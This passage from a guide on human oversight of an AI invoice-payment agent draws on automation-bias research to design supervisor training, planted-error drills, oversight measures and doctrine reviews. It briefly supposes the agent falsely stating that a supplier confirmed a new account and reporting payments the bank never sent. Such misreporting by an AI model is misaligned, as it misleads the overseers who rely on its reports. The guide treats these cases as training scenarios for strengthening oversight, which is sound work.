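The comparison does not show that longer preparation prevents accidents, and Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers trained for the right length of time. Reviewing invoices also takes far less skill than fighting an air battle. But a company can still copy the sequence, in which a trainee first watches, then works beside an experienced colleague, and works alone only after passing a test on realistic cases. Israeli operators also had to retake practical exams,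 and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Similarly, a supervisor who fails a retest could review payments with a colleague until she passes.

The Army tried some of these ideas on a small scale. In his Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley describes a demonstration in which expert instructors coached members of an operational Patriot unit. He reports positive results but gives no figures.

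*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a related tool in more detail. The researchers built laptop exercises in which a soldier studies a series of still radar images, decides what to do and selects the reasons. The software compares the answers with those of experienced Patriot operators. Twenty soldiers worked through five modules in a little over two hours. They averaged 76% on the simplest module and between 42% and 53% on the three hardest. Afterwards they judged that their skills had improved in six of 11 areas.

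These results show that the exercises were difficult enough, but not that they work, because the trial had no control group and no later test. Graves and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the soldiers would make better decisions in real operations. Before the session, six of the 20 soldiers reported that their training had never, or only occasionally, required them to deal with wrongly classified tracks. The sample is tiny, but the soldiers reported this more than a decade after misclassified tracks led to three deaths.

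The exercises did not reproduce Patriot's controls or its secret capabilities, yet 18 of the 20 soldiers called the scenarios realistic. Some disagreed with the experts' answers, in one case because their own unit had different rules. A company that processes invoices could train people in much the same way, by having them spend an hour debating old invoices mixed with a few forgeries.

### Practice with an aid that fails

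Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested more directly whether people check a system more after seeing it fail. Engineering students volunteered to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid warned them of faults, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check each diagnosis against the raw readings.

In an early experiment, some students saw a diagnostic aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) point out in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that this group did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported no fault.

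Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure with 23 students. All had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, about half also faced two faults that the aid did not report. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a false diagnosis.

| Failure in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also met missed faults |
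|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| False diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Practice with faults that the aid missed helped people notice such faults, but it did not make them question a false diagnosis. The students who had only been warned improved sharply after the aid failed them once in the test, so they seem to have learned from that failure what they had not learned from the warning. Each percentage for the missed faults is based on only about ten people.

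Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a false diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. Nearly all of that difference came from the shorter sessions, in which the aid gave only five correct diagnoses before the final false one. In those sessions, none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure followed the final diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. In the longer sessions, with 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours, the numbers were 2 and 3 out of 22, too close to show a benefit. But the students who had seen an early failure checked slightly more thoroughly during those two hours, opening 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others.

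The Berlin students kept up their extra checking for longer than people stayed alert in the experiment with coding agents, where alertness seemed to fade after one correct task. It may have helped that the students had first learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. But it is unclear whether the extra checking still prevented mistakes after two hours, and nobody tracked the participants over the following weeks. A company should therefore repeat the practice rather than assume that its effect lasts.

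The mistakes in the larger experiment also suggest that forcing supervisors to open a record may not be enough. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five appeared not to have taken the readings in. If the invoice company makes its supervisor open the supplier's file before she releases a payment, it will learn only that she opened it. It could instead ask her to type the last four digits of the account number she finds there.

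Practice with one kind of failure may not prepare a supervisor for another, so training should include each kind that the agent could produce. For example, the agent might pass a forged invoice without comment in one exercise, falsely state that the supplier has confirmed a new account in another, and report a payment that the bank never sent in a third.

Researchers disagree about how much training helps against automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which people did better after researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Both findings can be true if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

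In the same flight-simulator study, crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. The invoice company should therefore not expect much from a second approver who looks at the same screen. If it requires two people to approve a very large payment, one could phone the supplier while the other asks the warehouse what arrived.

### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

Many companies will train supervisors with a general course on what AI can and cannot do. A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 gives reason to doubt that this protects them from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

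The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to each of two groups. Every doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group was which.

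| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores average all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the gap there was about 28 points, twice the overall gap. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

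The trial had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it can't show whether the course helped. But graduates clearly remained vulnerable, and a company should not treat a course certificate as evidence that a supervisor will catch errors. A similar course would probably satisfy the EU's weakened duty to support AI literacy among staff.

Courses may still be worthwhile because they could help people make better use of good advice, even if they don't protect against bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI training.

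Some medical educators now combine lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The Berlin experiments suggest that such practice is most useful when the software sometimes gives wrong answers.

### How to run a drill with planted errors

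A company can continue this practice on the job by planting errors in the supervisor's normal work. At the invoice company, someone outside the accounts team could add one fake invoice a day to the 21 that she already reviews. She should know that the company does this, but not when. The person who runs the drill could follow these rules:

1. Use a payee account that the bank portal always refuses, so that no money leaves even if the supervisor approves the invoice.
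2. Have a colleague answer the supplier's phone number, so that no real supplier gets a call about a fraud that never happened.
3. Tell the supervisor as soon as she rejects or releases the invoice, and explain what was wrong with it.
4. If she orders a full halt because of a fake invoice, end the drill within minutes and count the halt as a success.
5. Remove every fake invoice from the ledger by the end of the day.
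6. Plant nothing while the company is dealing with a real incident.

Prompt feedback also keeps fake invoices from triggering the doctrine's rule for halting payments. The supervisor must stop all payments if reviews find four wrong ones in a day, and a fake invoice should not count towards the four. The company should use her misses to choose what she practises next. It should not discipline her for them, because she would then start rejecting anything doubtful to protect herself.

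The errors planted in drills should vary in how hard they are to detect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. If every fake invoice has a visibly wrong total, a supervisor may do well in drills and still miss a forgery that only a phone call would expose.

Drills also make errors more common. About 4% of the payments flagged by the stricter warning sign are wrong, and one planted error a day raises that to about 8%. People tend to notice a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the drills may help keep the supervisor alert. But if the company stops planting errors, her catch rate may fall below the rate measured during the drills.

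Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and an invented forgery may be cruder than a real one. Placing a fake invoice in the supervisor's queue doesn't test whether the warning sign would have flagged it. To test that, the company should give some forged invoices to a copy of the agent that has no access to the bank and see which ones would reach her.

A supervisor who can spot a bad invoice may still hesitate to stop 1,000 payments, so the company should rehearse a full halt separately. The rehearsals should include calling the duty officer and removing the agent's other logins, and some should take place at night.

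### What 18 out of 20 permits

Suppose a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted errors. Her score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so she could be missing nearly one error in three.

This is good enough for her to keep reviewing flagged payments. If she catches only 68% of errors, the company should hold a $40,000 payment when the chance that it is wrong is above about 0.46%. For flagged payments, that chance is almost 4%.

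Her catch rate is not good enough to make her the only safeguard against a serious loss. The company should keep its daily cap on payments and should fix known faults in the agent, even if she would probably catch the resulting errors. It also can't yet be confident that she catches at least 80% of errors, as the earlier calculations assumed. If she kept catching nine in ten, the company would need about 70 planted errors before the bottom of the range rose above 80%. At one each working day, that would take 14 weeks. Even if she caught 20 out of 20, her true rate could be as low as 83%.

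A supervisor can score well overall and still have a serious weakness with one kind of fake. If four of the 20 fakes were forged letters about new bank details and she missed two of them, her true rate of catching such letters could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The company should plant more of those letters before drawing any conclusion about them. It should also vary the fakes, because 20 copies of the same forgery would show little about how well she catches other kinds.

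The interval describes one supervisor's performance only if she did all the reviews. When three supervisors share the 20 errors, it describes the team's performance, and one of them may be doing much worse than the others.

### Four measures and how each can mislead

Drills show how people perform on invented cases. The company also needs to track what happens in ordinary work, which takes more than one measure.

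| Measure | Why it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Missed halts: a mandatory trigger occurred and nobody stopped the payments | The company counts only those it discovers | A search of bank records for every time a trigger occurred |
| Needless halts | A low number may mean good judgement or fear of halting | The losses that useful halts prevented |
| Time from trigger to halt | The average leaves out triggers that nobody noticed | The share of all triggers that led to a halt in time |
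| Override rate by person | It depends on how often the agent is wrong and which payments she sees | How many planted errors the same person caught |

A company that stops auditing will soon report fewer missed halts, because nobody is finding them. The cheapest remedy is to have software search the bank's records each month for conditions that should have led to a halt. The software can find only conditions that appear in the records, such as two changed accounts in a day.

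Average response times have a similar flaw, because they leave out the triggers that staff missed. Suppose five triggers occurred last quarter, and staff had five minutes to halt payments after each one. They halted payments after two, three and four minutes in three cases and never noticed the other two. The average response time is three minutes, but staff met the limit in only three of the five cases.

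Override rates are the hardest to interpret. In a month of 20 working days, about 16 of the flagged payments are wrong, and a supervisor who catches 80% of them changes or refuses about 13. If that number falls to six, the agent may be making half as many errors, or it may be making as many as before while the supervisor catches only 40% of them.

The month's 20 planted errors help to tell these apart. She should catch about 16 if she is as attentive as before, but only about eight if her catch rate has halved. The treasurer's random checks of released payments add evidence about real errors.

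Both explanations can be true at once, because people tend to catch fewer of a system's failures when it is more reliable, as *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports. The company should therefore plant more errors after an upgrade.

The company should compare supervisors' overrides only on similar payments and over many months. If three supervisors share 16 wrong payments a month, each sees about five, so a difference of one or two overrides means very little. A supervisor who handles new suppliers will also override more often than one who handles the office rent. The company should never set a target for overrides, because people can meet it by refusing good payments or releasing bad ones.

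### What should force a revision

A company should review its doctrine on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, because a slow decline in attention may not cause any event that people notice. Some events should also trigger an immediate review.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent may make different mistakes | Rerun the test invoices and train supervisors on any new faults before the agent pays under its normal limits |
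| New tool or permission | The agent can do new kinds of harm | List what the new access allows and decide which actions need approval before switching it on |
| Incident | A safeguard failed or did not exist | Find out which one, and search for earlier cases |
| Near miss | A safeguard may have failed without causing a loss | Investigate as though the money had gone |

Patriot's history shows why changes to a system should lead to new training. Hawley was mildly surprised by how often a design change forced the Army to change its procedures and training. Finishing a course does not prove that people are ready, though. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) describe watching a Patriot unit prepare for a test of upgraded software. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach the required level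 of performance. The invoice company should therefore let a supervisor oversee a new version of the agent only after she has passed a test on it.

Near misses are easy to ignore. If the agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier returns the second payment, the company loses nothing. But the same fault could send a second payment to someone who keeps it.

Hawley and colleagues recommend learning from high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, which operate in dangerous conditions with few accidents. These organisations study near misses as signs of a wider weakness and look for ways to fix the whole system rather than one item. This account describes successful organisations but does not test what made them successful. Hawley and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to stay wary all the time.

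### Who reviews the doctrine

The invoice company could give the job to five people:

- the treasurer, who approves the final text
- a supervisor who reviews payments every week
- the agent's owner
- an IT employee who knows how to remove its access
- someone from outside these teams, such as the warehouse manager

The supervisor should write the first draft of any change to a trigger, because she knows which warnings waste her time and which instructions she can't carry out. Hawley and colleagues describe high-reliability organisations in which the people with the most expertise make the decisions, whatever their rank. The agent's owner should explain what has changed in the agent but should not be able to approve a weaker rule alone, since halts make the owner's work harder. In a company with three accounts staff, one person may have to fill several of these roles, but an outsider should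 still read the revised rule.

After an incident, the group should first ask whether an existing rule covered it. Suppose the agent paid a forged invoice after a letter announced that the supplier had a new finance director and a new bank account. The company's doctrine already requires a phone call whenever an account changes, so adding a rule about letters that mention new directors would not fix what went wrong. If the supervisor skipped the call because she had 60 payments waiting, the company has to reduce her workload. If somebody entered the new account through a screen that does not trigger a hold, the company has to fix that screen.

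### Keeping revisions from only adding rules

Adding a rule after an incident looks reasonable, and people get little credit for removing one. Over a few years, a one-page doctrine can therefore grow into a manual that nobody reads during a halt.

The most useful restraint on adding triggers is a limit on reviewers' time. The supervisor can do 32 careful reviews a day. The current triggers produce about 21 and the daily drill adds one, which leaves room for about ten more. If a proposed trigger would flag 15 more payments a day, the group must narrow it, remove another trigger or pay for more staff.

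Every trigger should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year away. Before renewing one, the group should check how many payments it flagged, how many errors it caught and how much money those errors would have cost. If a trigger flagged 400 payments, caught nothing and covers only small amounts, the group should probably let it expire.

A trigger that has never caught anything may still be protecting the company against a rare disaster, such as an attempt to empty its reserve account. Before letting the trigger expire, the group should test whether another safeguard would stop the same thing. It can switch the trigger off in a copy of the agent, have the copy try to empty a dummy bank account, and keep the trigger if the payment goes through.
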